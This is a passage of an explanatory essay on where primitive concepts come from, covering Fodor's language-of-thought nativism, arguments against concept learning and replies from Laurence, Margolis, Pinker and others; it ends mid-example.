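# Where Primitive Concepts Come From: Nativism, Empiricism and Concept Learning in a Language of Thought

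## What is a primitive concept, and why does a language of thought need some?

A concept, as most cognitive scientists use the word, is a mental representation that can form part of a thought. The thought that dogs bark combines a representation of dogs with a representation of barking, conventionally written DOG and BARK. PURPLE ACCORDION is a complex concept because it has PURPLE and ACCORDION as parts. A concept is primitive if no other concepts in the same mind are parts of it. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the seventeenth century about where the simplest concepts come from. The modern dispute began with the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued from 1975 onwards that nobody can learn a new primitive.

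The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes two rivals to the representational view. On one, having the concept CAT is an ability, such as being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. On the other, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express. Questions about origins are easiest to state for representations, because one can ask what a representation consists of and what the mind contained before it appeared. Most of the literature on acquiring concepts assumes the representational view.

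A concept is different from the information a person stores under it. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, reserves "concept" for the representation and uses "conceptions" for the information: beliefs about birds, an image of a typical bird, memories of particular birds. Someone who finds out that birds have feathers already has BIRD and gains a conception. Nobody doubts that people learn conceptions, but how they come to have BIRD is disputed. Shea also reports a widely used test for whether a representation is a concept, the generality constraint. Under this test, a person who has ANJI, BRYCE and LOVES must be able to think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. Much of what goes on in the mind fails the test. For example, English speakers can hear a sharp difference between the sounds "r" and "l" without having a representation of "r" that they could use in deliberate thinking.

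### What the language of thought hypothesis adds

The claim that thoughts have concepts as parts leaves open how the parts fit together. The language of thought hypothesis explains this by likening thinking to using a language. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham worked out a version around 1323, and Fodor revived the idea in his book *The Language of Thought* (1975). Proponents often call the inner language Mentalese. It is not English or Spanish, and is usually compared to a formal language such as a computer's machine code.

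Mentalese has symbols, the simplest of which are primitive concepts, and rules for combining them. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, point out that people can think that the wave crashed on the beach, but "beach on crashed the wave the" corresponds to no thought. The meaning of a complex symbol depends only on what its parts mean and how the rules have arranged them, which philosophers call compositionality. "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" are different thoughts because they arrange the same parts differently. Pictures lack parts of this sort. Deleting "red" from "a red dog" leaves "a dog", but the patch of a picture that shows the redness also shows the dog's shape.

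The main reason to believe the hypothesis is that people can think an apparently unlimited number of new thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the series "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter", "to John's daughter's daughter", "to John's daughter's daughter's daughter", and so on. A finite brain could not store each of these separately, but it could produce them all from a finite stock of symbols if the rules for combining symbols can apply again to their own results. Sceptics reply that people only ever think a finite number of thoughts, so the unlimited capacity is an idealisation and needs no explaining.

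A companion argument avoids that reply. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if the two thoughts share their parts. The evidence comes largely from speech and introspection, so it is weaker for infants and animals. Neither argument shows that all thinking has this form, and Fodor himself allowed for mental images alongside Mentalese.

### Why the analysis has to stop

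If BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, UNMARRIED may in turn consist of NOT and MARRIED, and MARRIED may have parts of its own. On Fodor's account of what it is for one symbol to be part of another, thinking with a complex symbol uses all its parts at the same time. If the parts never ended, a person thinking about a bachelor would therefore need infinitely many symbols in mind at once. If instead MARRIED contained HUSBAND and HUSBAND contained MARRIED, MARRIED would be part of itself, and spelling it out would also take forever. (Dictionaries do go in circles, but their readers already know most of the words.) So every complex concept must ultimately be built from concepts that have no conceptual parts.

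This shows that there are primitives, but not which concepts they are or that they match the words of a language. A lexical concept is one that a single word or morpheme expresses, such as DOG or CARBURETOR. Whether a concept is lexical depends on the available vocabulary, while whether it is primitive depends on its make-up in somebody's mind. On the traditional definition, BACHELOR is both lexical and complex. *50,000 Innate Concepts* cites it as the standard example, though Fodor came to regard it as untypical. Someone could also have a primitive concept without knowing a word for it.

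A primitive concept may still have a complicated basis in the brain and many beliefs attached to it. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, define "primitive" relative to a given mind, so a concept that is primitive for one person could be complex for another. It is still mostly unknown which concepts are primitive. Porot and Mandelbaum, who favour the language of thought hypothesis, write that the atomic concepts of infants and animals are largely unknown.

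### A world of eight kinds of object

Imagine a creature whose world contains eight kinds of object, each red or blue, a circle or a triangle, and small or large. Its language of thought has the primitive concepts RED, CIRCLE and SMALL and the primitive operators AND, OR and NOT. It needs no separate symbol for blue, because NOT RED picks out exactly the blue things.

This creature can form a concept for any collection of the eight kinds. Each kind has its own formula. For example, RED AND CIRCLE AND SMALL applies only to small red circles, and (NOT RED) AND CIRCLE AND (NOT SMALL) applies only to large blue circles. The creature can pick out several kinds by joining their formulas with OR. Each kind is either in a collection or out of it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 collections, including the empty one, which RED AND (NOT RED) expresses.

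The creature can write endlessly many formulas, since it can always put NOT NOT in front of one it already has, but each formula picks out one of those 256 collections. These collections make up the compositional closure of its primitives, meaning everything it can express by combining the primitives in permitted ways. A system's expressive power is the range of things it can express, given its primitives and rules.

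Expressive power depends on the operators as much as on the features. The creature would lose nothing without OR, because NOT ((NOT RED) AND (NOT CIRCLE)) is equivalent to RED OR CIRCLE. Without NOT, it could pick out only 18 collections instead of 256, and blue things would not be one of them. A second creature with the same operators but BLUE in place of RED would have the same expressive power as the first, though RED would be primitive in the first mind and complex in the second. So we cannot tell which of a mind's concepts are primitive just from knowing what it can think.

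Suppose the creature encounters two small red circles, only one of which is sweet. No formula in its language, however long, applies to one and not the other. RED, CIRCLE and SMALL each apply to both objects, and whether a formula built with NOT, AND and OR applies to an object depends only on whether its parts do. With SWEET as an additional primitive, the creature could distinguish 16 kinds of object and pick out 2¹⁶ = 65,536 collections of them.

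Psychologists have run very similar experiments. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a large one by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, in which people saw sets of objects differing in colour, shape and size and had to work out which ones were "wudsy". Of the 108 concepts in the study, 34 were rules that used only features and operators like those above, such as "blue or a circle". People did well above chance, though far from perfectly. In models of such tasks, the learner searches a hypothesis space, the set of all hypotheses it could consider, which is usually the compositional closure of some primitives. A learner with the creature's primitives could find "blue or a circle" after enough examples, but no number of examples would lead it to "sweet".

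Not every system can gain expressive power as the creature's language does. Rule and Piantadosi contrast limited systems, where a new primitive can make new things expressible, with Turing-universal ones, which can already express every possible computation. They argue that human minds are universal, so people cannot gain expressive power in principle, though they can still gain plenty in practice because their memory and time are limited. It is less clear how far this helps with a case like SWEET, because a universal computer that receives only colour, shape and size still cannot tell the sweet circle from the other one.

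### Learned, acquired, triggered, innate

The creature might come to have SWEET in several ways, which the literature often conflates. To acquire a concept is to come to have it, by whatever route. Learning is narrower. On Fodor's understanding, experience has to bear on the concept as evidence, so that tasting sweet things gives the learner some reason to think SWEET applies to those things and not to others. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, quote Fodor's contrasting cases, in which a person gets a concept by surgical implantation, by swallowing a pill or by a blow to the head. A creature that got SWEET from a bump on the head would have acquired the concept without learning it, and it would be odd to call the concept innate.

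Triggering lies somewhere between these. A triggered concept appears because an experience sets off a built-in process, without the experience serving as evidence for anything. The first taste of sugar might trigger SWEET, but so might a loud noise, if the creature's biology happened to connect the two. Fodor counted triggered concepts as innate because, in his view, an organism's biology fixes both which concepts it could have and which stimuli would bring them out. On this usage an innate concept need not be present at birth, just as teeth come through months later without being learned. Rule and Piantadosi note, however, that Fodor never defined innateness explicitly and only sometimes treated "unlearned" as equivalent to "innate". The difference became important in 2008, when he concluded that no concept is ever learned but allowed that perhaps none is innate either.

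In *Fodor's nativism*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with Fodor that people do not generally get their concepts by confirming definitions. But he objects that the experiences that lead to most lexical concepts are not arbitrary, and that the mind does a good deal of processing on them. Both points are hard to reconcile with the idea that experience merely triggers concepts.

### The main answers

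Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where a mind that thinks in a language of thought gets its primitives. Fodor's best-known view, radical concept nativism, is that nearly all lexical concepts are innate, even CARBURETOR, and that experience merely triggers them. Piattelli-Palmarini's *Fodor and the Innateness of All Basic Concepts* (2017) is a recent defence. More moderate nativists posit a smaller innate stock, often together with learning mechanisms specialised for particular subjects. Laurence and Margolis's *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024) rejects Fodor's view and defends a moderate nativism that is still generous about what is innate. Empiricists in the tradition of John Locke and David Hume hold that the senses supply the basic materials and that a few general-purpose learning mechanisms build everything else from them. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues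 that children learn new primitives by what she calls bootstrapping, in which they first use symbols as placeholders and give them meaning later.

Others think a primitive concept has parts that are not themselves concepts. The parts might be pieces of perceptual information, for example, which a learner could assemble into something that no combination of its existing concepts expresses. Rule and Piantadosi are largely sympathetic to such proposals, and they also describe how a radical nativist would reply. On that reply, the learner must have some way of representing the pieces, and so must already have been able to represent whatever it could assemble from them.

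## Why would it be impossible to learn a primitive concept?

Fodor's argument starts from a type of experiment that psychologists had long used to study learning. An experimenter shows a subject cards with coloured shapes and asks whether each one is "flurg". The subject has never heard the word, so can only guess at first, and the experimenter says whether each guess is right. Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, describe a version in which "flurg" means green. A subject who hears that a green circle is flurg might suppose that all circles are. When the experimenter says that a red circle is not flurg, the subject has to try another hypothesis, and eventually settles on green and sorts the cards reliably.

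Psychologists called this concept learning, but Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* that the subject had not learned a concept. Someone who could not already think of things as green could not notice that the accepted cards were the green ones, or guess that flurg things are green, however many cards they saw. So the subject had GREEN before seeing any cards, and learned only that "flurg" applies to green things.

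Suppose someone tries to learn a concept C, primitive or not, by testing hypotheses. The hypothesis they accept must identify C by stating what a thing has to be like for C to apply to it, and stating this takes some concept, which Fodor labelled Φ. Japola-DesVergnes (2013), in *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism*, quotes his next step, that whatever satisfies the conditions for being Φ "is the concept Φ". So if the hypothesis is true, C and Φ are the same concept, and the learner already had C. If it is false, the learner has not learned C.

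Similar complaints go back at least to the nineteenth century. In *LOT 2*, a review of Fodor's 2008 book of the same name, Wilson quotes the logician Christoph Sigwart, who compared forming concepts by abstraction to hunting for one's spectacles while looking through them.

### Belief fixation and expressive power

Fodor calls what the subject does belief fixation, in which experience settles which of the subject's existing concepts fits. In a debate with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, published in 1980, he stressed that this differs from acquiring a concept. Piaget held that children learn their way through a series of stages, each with a more powerful conceptual system than the one before. Fodor objected that a child at the weaker stage cannot frame a hypothesis that only the stronger system can express. *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (2014), a linguist's blog post, explains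 that he did not deny that the later system might be stronger. On his view, new concepts might mature, but children could not infer them from evidence.

The same reasoning led Fodor to claim that learning cannot raise expressive power. If a concept is a combination of concepts the learner already has, the learner can already express it, as the creature in the world of eight kinds of object could with "blue or a circle". If it is not, none of the hypotheses the learner can frame expresses it, so the learner has nothing to test and confirm, as in the creature's case with SWEET. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the way writing more Python cannot make Python able to express something new.

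According to Amini (2023) in *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, Fodor concludes from this that nobody can learn a language whose predicates pick out things they cannot already represent. A child who learns English by working out what its words apply to must therefore start with an inner language at least as expressive as English.

In the 2014 post, the linguist calls the core of this argument nearly a tautology, because every theory of learning describes a learner choosing among options, and choosing cannot create the options. The linguist compares this with an old dispute in immunology over whether a germ instructs the body how to make an antibody or selects one the body can already produce. On Fodor's view, all existing theories of learning are theories of selection.

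A commenter on the post pointed out a gap between the near-tautology about a learner's options and nativism. People obviously have an innate capacity to acquire SMARTPHONE, and Louis XIV presumably had it too, but he did not have the concept. The near-tautology implies only that learners have such capacities. To conclude that they have the concepts, Fodor also needs to claim that learners already possess whatever they could put into a hypothesis. Bayesian models raise the same issue, because a model's hypothesis space may contain hypotheses that the model never evaluates. Fodor changed his mind about this claim between 1981 and 2008.

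### 1981: only complex concepts are learnable

In "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy" (1981), Fodor allowed that people might learn complex concepts. Suppose "flurg" means green or square. A subject can record the evidence using only GREEN and SQUARE, noting that one card was flurg and green and another was flurg and square. The subject can then combine these concepts into GREEN OR SQUARE when forming the hypothesis.

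But the hypothesis contains GREEN OR SQUARE before any evidence has confirmed it, so the subject seems to have had that concept too. As Rule and Piantadosi explain, Fodor suggested that a mind might keep candidate concepts apart from the rest of its thinking. The subject could test GREEN OR SQUARE against the cards, but could not reason or remember with it until the evidence supported it. The subject would then have gained a concept by a rational process, which is what Fodor required of learning.

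This proposal fits the generality constraint. A representation that can appear only in guesses about "flurg" does not yet combine freely with the subject's other concepts, so it is reasonable to say the subject does not yet have the concept.

The proposal does not help with GREEN, because GREEN has no parts that the subject could use to describe the evidence beforehand. So in 1981 Fodor held that people could learn complex concepts but not primitive ones. He also held that lexical concepts almost never have parts, mainly because attempts to define them had failed. Together, these views imply that nearly all lexical concepts are innate. Laurence and Margolis put the number at 60,000 or more, since an ordinary adult knows at least that many words. They think the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s half a million or so words would give a better estimate, because people can acquire concepts for words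 they don't know. Fodor did not expect to persuade his readers and said he was "not convinced" himself.

On this account, empiricists and nativists both accept that primitive concepts are unlearned but disagree about how many there are, because empiricists think most lexical concepts are built from a small set of sensory ones.

### Which premise is false?

Laurence and Margolis set out the 1981 argument in seven steps, which are in substance:

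1. Apart from miracles and futuristic science, every concept is either learned or innate.
2. People learn concepts only by testing hypotheses.
3. Any concept they acquire that way, trivial cases aside, has other concepts as parts.
4. Lexical concepts do not have parts.
5. So people do not acquire lexical concepts by testing hypotheses.
6. So people do not learn lexical concepts.
7. Therefore, lexical concepts are innate.

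The last three steps follow from the first four, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of those four.

Some critics deny that every concept is either learned or innate. Jerry Samet pointed out that people catch colds without learning them or having them innately. Laurence and Margolis find this comparison unhelpful as it stands, because nobody has explained how a person could catch a concept. Fodor himself came to deny that concepts must be learned or innate in 1998, when he suggested that a brain process outside the reach of psychology might produce them. Japola-DesVergnes traces the premise to Fodor's definition of triggering. He held that experience can only trigger a concept that is already there, but she finds no argument for this in his work, and an innate mechanism for producing concepts need not contain any concepts.

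The claim that all concept learning is hypothesis testing has attracted more opposition. Samet and Owen Flanagan observed that people can learn to avoid a food after a single bad experience, and that they learn to swing a golf club without testing hypotheses. Laurence and Margolis reply that it is unclear how either kind of learning would yield a concept. In the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), the transcript of a symposium at which Fodor also spoke, the psychologist Jean Mandler argues that newborns cannot be testing hypotheses, because they have no concepts in which to frame them. She thinks they form their first concepts by redescribing what they see in terms of a few innate spatial notions. That would explain how infants form their first concepts without testing hypotheses, but it does not show that anyone can learn a primitive,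 since the spatial notions are innate.

Wilson objects that a learner's symbols need not keep their original meanings. Programmers often reuse a routine written to predict a projectile's flight to calculate how far a rope will sag, because the mathematics is the same. Symbols that stood for features of the projectile then stand for something else. Wilson suggests that brains reuse old routines in a similar way, for instance when mathematicians apply spatial intuition to non-spatial subjects. If so, people could start thinking about new things without stating a hypothesis in a vocabulary whose meanings are already fixed. Wilson offers this as a framework and does not work through how anyone acquires a particular concept.

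Many linguists and psychologists instead reject Fodor's claim that lexical concepts lack parts. Ray Jackendoff accepts the logic of the argument "unconditionally" but thinks Fodor is wrong about the evidence. Beth Levin and Steven Pinker take the argument as a reason to study how word meanings break down into parts, since those parts would show which concepts are innate.

The philosopher Ned Block questions the division into primitive and complex concepts, so his answer does not fit neatly under any one premise. He recalls meeting "energy", "momentum", "acceleration" and "mass" all at once in his first physics course. He learned how they related to one another, how some of them related to familiar terms, and how to get the right numbers out of them, but nobody defined them in words he already knew. Laurence and Margolis agree that Fodor overlooked this possibility, but they warn that if a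 concept's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, no two people with different beliefs share a concept, and nobody can acquire one concept without acquiring all of them. Block therefore needs to say which relations matter, and philosophers have not agreed on how to do that.

Laurence and Margolis also show that Fodor does not need the claim about hypothesis testing. Hume held that the imagination can join the idea of a horse to the idea of wings without any hypothesis. A statistical mechanism might likewise assemble a concept out of features that tend to occur together. But in both cases the new concept has parts, and Fodor denied that lexical concepts have any. The argument therefore survives in a simpler form:

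1. Apart from miracles and futuristic science, every concept is either innate or a construction out of primitive concepts.
2. Constructions have parts.
3. Lexical concepts do not have parts.
4. So lexical concepts are not constructions.
5. Therefore, lexical concepts are innate.

This version depends heavily on the assumption that any concept that is not innate must be built out of others. Jackendoff, Levin and Pinker share that assumption with Fodor. Even if they are right that CARBURETOR has parts, they have conceded that people can learn only concepts that can be composed from their innate primitives. Laurence and Margolis reject the assumption and argue that people can learn new primitives.

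### Two replies that reject the conclusion

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that evolution could not have given people an innate stock of concepts that includes CARBURETOR, because it would have had to anticipate every future physical and cultural environment. This argument is not decisive on its own, since evolution often equips organisms for things their ancestors never met. For example, the immune system can produce antibodies against synthetic chemicals because it shuffles a limited set of gene segments into an enormous number of combinations. A language of thought could similarly handle new inventions if the concepts for them were combinations of old ones. But Fodor regards CARBURETOR as primitive, so he cannot give this reply, and Putnam's objection does count against him.

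Laurence and Margolis agree that if they had to choose between Darwin and Fodor, they would choose Darwin. But they object that Putnam gives a reason to think some premise is false without indicating which. If lexical concepts have parts, psychologists should look for them, and if people can learn without testing hypotheses, psychologists should find out how. They compare Fodor's argument to Zeno's paradoxes, which seem to prove that nobody can cross a room. Nobody believes that conclusion, but finding the mistake can still teach us something about space and time.

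In 1986 Patricia Churchland wrote that it was "difficult to take such an idea seriously", and concluded that the language of thought hypothesis must be false if it led to it. But giving up the hypothesis would not remove the problem, because none of the seven steps is about a language of thought. Many empiricists have also accepted some version of the hypothesis without accepting Fodor's nativism. Rule and Piantadosi point out that the design of a neural network fixes in advance the range of settings its connections can have, and that training only picks one of them. Someone who preferred neural networks to inner symbols would therefore still have to explain how learning can add to the options a learner starts with.

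### 2005 and 2008: complex concepts too

At the 2005 symposium, Fodor said he had come to dislike his old argument because it relied on the contentious premise that most concepts are primitive. He did not think its conclusion was wrong, and he now thought he could argue for it without that premise. His new version keeps the premise that learning a concept consists of framing and confirming hypotheses. Its next premise is that anyone who can think about being C has the concept C. But to frame the hypothesis that a concept expresses the property of being C, one has to think about being C. So nobody can learn a concept they do not already have.

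Fodor illustrated this with BACHELOR, assuming for the sake of argument that it means UNMARRIED MAN. To learn the concept, a person must confirm that it expresses the property of being an unmarried man, which requires thinking about that property. But anyone who can do that already has BACHELOR. In *LOT 2* (2008), he made the same point with GREEN OR TRIANGULAR and called his earlier willingness to exempt complex concepts "a failure of nerve". He now held that "the whole notion of concept learning is per se confused", and that seeing this requires no evidence about which concepts have parts. He no longer inferred that all concepts are innate, since people might acquire them through a brain process that is not learning.

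In this version, unlike the 1981 one, Fodor claims that thinking about being C is enough for having C. In 1981, he allowed that a subject could entertain GREEN OR SQUARE as a hypothesis without yet possessing it. Rule and Piantadosi note that he used "thinking of" something interchangeably with "bringing before the mind as such" and defined neither phrase. Someone who takes possessing a concept to include being able to remember it and reason with it can still accept his earlier view.

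At the symposium, Fodor blamed resistance to his argument on a common mistake about what it is to have a concept. He said psychologists tend to treat having a concept as being able to sort things, when sorting is only one sign of having it. People can think about things they cannot sort. For example, many people think about elms but cannot tell them from beeches. He also claimed that nobody can sort things they cannot think about, which is less plausible, given how easily English speakers tell "r" from "l".

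### The dancer

Margolis and Laurence reply to the 2008 version with an example that takes longer than guessing about a card. A student of Scottish country dancing has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a dance with eight moves. She watches the others practise and tries to represent the sequence to herself. At first she leaves moves out, and she knows she has made mistakes. She corrects something each time she watches, until only one move is missing. The last time, she sees that the dancers cast up before the final turn. Now certain of the sequence, she puts together a complex concept with all eight moves in order.

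The dancer has all her evidence before she forms the full eight-part concept, so she never holds it as a guess awaiting confirmation. Her observations explain why she formed this concept and not another, so acquiring it is not like making a lucky guess or getting a blow to the head. Fodor claimed to show that concept learning by hypothesis testing is impossible in principle, so one such case is enough to refute him. Margolis and Laurence think there are many others, such as learning a recipe, a knot or a chess strategy.

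A defender of Fodor could say that the dancer's last thought, roughly "the sequence I had, with casting up before the final turn", already picks out the whole dance. But Fodor allowed that two concepts can differ even though they apply to exactly the same things, if the mental symbols differ in form. On his own principles, then, the dancer could have that thought and still lack a concept that lists all eight moves.

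Some dancers would be less confident, and would form the full concept and then watch again to check it. Margolis and Laurence offer three ways of describing this case without circularity:

- The dancer learned the concept when she formed it, since she formed it in response to what she saw. The later viewings taught her something else, that the concept fits the dance.
- The later checking is part of what makes this a case of learning, but the learning still happened when she formed the concept. They borrow this idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that someone who poisons a traveller's water kills the traveller at the moment of pouring, although the death comes later.
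- The learning was a process that took some time, and it included both forming the concept and checking it.

Describing the learning as an extended process is the most natural of these, and it does not depend on any contested view about when events occur. It also shows that Fodor was wrong to assume that someone who has a concept before they finish learning it cannot be learning it, because gaining the concept can be one stage of the learning.

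Margolis and Laurence also argue that people can learn complex concepts without testing hypotheses. Someone who has BLACK and SWAN and sees a black swan for the first time may form BLACK SWAN immediately, and a logic student can put together VALID ARGUMENT from a teacher's definition. In both cases the mind forms a representation that matches what the person sees or hears, as it normally does in perception and language comprehension. Even if, as Fodor could insist, the mind is implicitly testing a hypothesis in these cases, there is no reason to think that the person explicitly represented BLACK SWAN beforehand, so the circularity disappears.

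### Why primitive concepts are still a problem

The dancer could learn Maxwell's Rant because she already had a concept for each of its moves. She may never have combined them in that order before she saw the dance, but she could have done so at any time. The concept she learned was within the compositional closure of the concepts she started with, so learning it did not change her expressive power. Her success is therefore no reason to doubt Fodor's 1975 claim that learning cannot increase expressive power.

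The example also depends on the concept having parts. The dancer could hold an incomplete version of the sequence, find evidence that most of it was right, and then supply what was missing. Nobody can do this with GREEN if it is primitive, because a concept without parts has no incomplete version. A subject who lacks GREEN can hypothesise that flurg things are circles, or large, or on the left-hand card, but correcting these guesses will not turn any of them into GREEN.

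Margolis and Laurence accept that primitive concepts need a separate answer. They use the name "Building Blocks Model" for the view that all learning consists of assembling concepts from an innate stock, and they illustrate it with Pinker's comparison to someone at an English typewriter, who can type endless new sentences but never a letter of Hebrew or Tamil. To show that minds are not limited in this way, one would have to describe a kind of learning that yields a new primitive without building it from old concepts.

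The more everyday concepts lack parts, as GREEN does, the more Fodor's argument limits learning. If CARBURETOR has parts, as the concept of Maxwell's Rant does, people can learn it the way the dancer learned hers, and the stock of innate concepts could be fairly small. If CARBURETOR has no parts, people can't learn it that way, and the same is true of most other concepts they have words for.

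## Are most word-sized concepts primitive?

Fodor thought nearly all lexical concepts lack parts, because philosophers and linguists had failed to define them and experiments had found no sign of hidden definitions. He also had to rule out other kinds of parts, such as a list of typical features.

### Defining "paint"

Fodor's main example was the verb "paint", as in "paint the fence". It should be easy to define, because the definition can use the noun "paint". Laurence and Margolis retrace his attempts, which start from the proposal that to paint something is to cover it with paint. But if a paint factory explodes and covers the onlookers with paint, neither the factory nor the explosion has painted them. The definition therefore has to require that an agent does the covering. Even so, an agent who kicks over a bucket of paint and covers their new shoes with it has not painted the shoes.

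Requiring the agent to act intentionally handles the bucket case but not the case of Michelangelo, who intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint. On Fodor's view, he was painting a picture on the ceiling, which is different from painting the ceiling. A further repair requires that covering the surface be the agent's primary intention at the time. But this would wrongly count Michelangelo as painting his brush whenever he dipped it, because his primary intention at that moment was to cover its tip with paint.

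Fodor stopped there. Because Michelangelo covered both the ceiling and the brush as a means to something else, one could revise the definition to require that the covering be an end in itself. But this would exclude ordinary painting, since people paint fences to keep out the damp. Laurence and Margolis suggest instead that Fodor's last definition might be correct after all. It is odd to say that Michelangelo painted his brush, but an odd remark can still be true.

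The linguist Paul Kiparsky, in *Remarks on denominal verbs*, points out that speakers largely agree about such cases. People who have only ever seen painting done with a brush readily apply *paint* to rolling, spraying and dipping, but not to an exploding vat. Fodor took such knowledge as a sign that the concept is innate. That knowledge could equally come from a few general concepts, such as INTENTION, that speakers share and use to understand many verbs.

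Other concepts have proved just as hard to define. In their survey *Concepts* (2003), Margolis and Laurence discuss a counterexample to the proposal that knowledge is justified true belief. Henry turns on the Wimbledon final and sees McEnroe beat Connors. Because of a camera fault, the network is showing a recording of last year's match, but McEnroe has in fact just beaten Connors again. Henry's belief that McEnroe is this year's champion is true and justified, but few people would say he knows it. Even defining BACHELOR as UNMARRIED MAN is doubtful, since the Pope is an unmarried man but doesn't seem to be a bachelor. The clear successes are concepts that people designed to have definitions, such as PRIME NUMBER.

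Defenders of definitions reply that people might use a definition tacitly, without being able to state it. The long record of failed attempts to state definitions is weak evidence against tacit definitions, but experiments might be able to detect them.

### The 1980 experiments

If understanding a word means recovering its definition, words with hidden definitions should take more effort to process. For example, if CONVINCE is CAUSE TO BELIEVE, it contains BELIEVE and should be harder to process. Margolis and Laurence report that nobody has shown this in the laboratory.

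Fodor, Garrett and colleagues (1980), in *Against definitions*, tested verbs such as "kill", which many linguists had analysed as "cause to die". Pitt (1999) explains the design in *In defense of definitions*. If "kill" means "cause to die", then "John killed Mary" contains a hidden clause, "Mary dies", which describes what John causes. Mary is the subject of that clause and has no direct grammatical relation to John. "John hit Mary" has no hidden clause, so Mary is the object of "hit". If listeners recover the hidden clause, they should judge "John" and "Mary" to be less closely related in "John killed Mary" than in "John hit Mary".

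The researchers collected such judgements with a rating method that the psycholinguist Willem Levelt had used to study sentence structure. They first checked that the ratings could detect differences not visible in the grammar. "John wanted an apple" and "John ate an apple" look alike, but only eating requires an actual apple, and the ratings for the two sentences differed. They found no difference between "killed" and "hit", and concluded that the definition of "killed" was not part of what listeners understand. Many cognitive scientists took the paper as the decisive case against definitions.

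Pitt argues that the result is uninformative. The difference between wanting and eating an apple does not come from a definition inside either verb, so the successful check does not show that the ratings can detect definitions. The researchers also could not have run the check on verbs like "kill", because they were trying to find out whether those verbs have definitions.

There is also direct evidence that people's sense of how closely two words are related does not follow the distance between them in the structure of the sentence. Gergely and Bever found this using three techniques in *Related intuitions and the mental representation of causative verbs* (1986). Judgments varied between sentences with identical structure, depending for instance on whether the nouns named concrete things and how directly one thing caused the other. Relatedness ratings could therefore have missed a hidden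 clause even if every listener recovered one.

This makes the 1980 result much weaker evidence against definitions, but it doesn't show that "kill" contains CAUSE. The absence of an effect for CONVINCE is still some evidence against definitions, though Margolis and Laurence allow that the experiments may not have been subtle enough to detect one.

### Why prototypes do not supply the parts

By the time Fodor wrote his 1981 paper, many psychologists had given up definitions in favour of prototypes. On this theory, BIRD has parts that represent features birds tend to have, such as flying and singing, and something counts as a bird if it has enough of them. The theory explains why people call a robin a better example of a bird than a chicken, and why they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. It also gives empiricists a way to explain how BIRD is learned, because a learner could assemble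 it by noticing which features go together.

Fodor's main objection is that prototypes do not combine as concepts do. The prototype of a pet is something like a dog or a cat, and that of a fish is something like a trout, but the prototype of a pet fish is a goldfish, which one could not work out from the other two. Some complex concepts have no prototype. There may be a typical grandmother, but there is no typical grandmother most of whose grandchildren are married to dentists. People still understand this phrase at once, so they must be combining something other than prototypes. In an interview with Jönsson and Brinck (2005), Fodor suggested that only reference, meaning what a concept applies to, seems to combine in the right way. PET FISH applies to whatever is both a pet and a fish, however untypical.

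Prototypes also give wrong results about what falls under a concept. Margolis and Laurence point out that Mrs Doubtfire, a grey-haired film character who is a man in disguise, fits the grandmother prototype better than the singer Tina Turner, who is a grandmother.

Defenders of prototypes answer that a concept has two components. A core determines what the concept applies to and combines with other cores, while a prototype helps people recognise examples quickly. PET FISH is then no problem, because only the cores of PET and FISH need to combine. But the argument about innateness now depends on the core. If the core is a definition, the defenders have to find the definitions that nobody could find before. If it has no parts, Fodor is right that learners cannot assemble it. The prototype might still explain how people recognise birds, but it would not make BIRD a concept built from simpler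 ones.

### Building verbs out of CAUSE, GO and UP

Levin, Pinker and Jackendoff accept the logic of Fodor's argument and look for a small set of elements from which to build word meanings. Rule and Piantadosi quote Jackendoff as saying that if one of his proposed primitives turned out to be learned, he would have to look for a deeper set.

The best evidence for such elements comes from grammar. Pinker's *The Stuff of Thought* (2007), which the philosopher M. J. Cain discusses in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, starts from a puzzle about verbs of putting. English speakers say both "load paper into the bin" and "load the bin with paper". But they say "pour milk into the glass" and not "pour the glass with milk", and "drench the shirt with water" and not "drench water onto the shirt". Children learn these restrictions even though adults rarely explain them.

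Pinker explains the pattern by the kind of event a verb describes. Someone who brushes or smears pushes a substance against a surface, acting on both at once, so English allows either to be the object of the verb. Someone who pours, drips or spills lets gravity move the liquid, so they act on the liquid directly and on the glass only indirectly. "Drench" describes what happens to the surface but not how the water got there. A child who understands that a new verb describes letting something fall can therefore tell which sentences it can appear in. Pinker finds thirteen such groups among verbs of this type, and draws similar conclusions from six other patterns in English. The recurring elements of meaning include causing, letting, moving, having and intending.

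Levin and Rappaport Hovav (2011), in *Conceptual Categories and Linguistic Categories I*, give evidence that speakers extend these patterns to verbs they have made up. One novelist wrote that a mockingbird "tweezers" a cricket from the grass, and another that a character "razored the heads off the matches". Both verbs behave like established verbs of removing, such as "rake" and "hose", and unlike verbs of attaching, such as "nail" and "staple". Some features that verbs share don't affect how they behave. "Hurry" and "gallop" both involve speed, but we can say "hurry to write a letter" and not "gallop to write a letter". The method can therefore show that a proposed element is wrong.

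Languages can also describe the same event with different elements. The Italian verb for blushing, "arrossire", literally means "become red" and takes the same auxiliary as other verbs for changes of state, while the Dutch "blozen" takes the auxiliary that goes with activities. Blushing is the same event in both countries, so the event itself can't easily explain the difference, but the difference makes sense if the two verbs represent the event differently.

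Evidence from child language supports the same conclusion. Stringer (2012) found that children as young as two years and ten months already had the grammar that such distinctions require, and argues that children acquire verb meanings piece by piece.

How might a child find the right combination of elements? Siskind (1996), in *A computational study of cross-situational techniques for learning word-to-meaning mappings*, gives a procedure. Suppose a child hears "John lifted the ball" and "Mary lifted the block" and represents what happened as:

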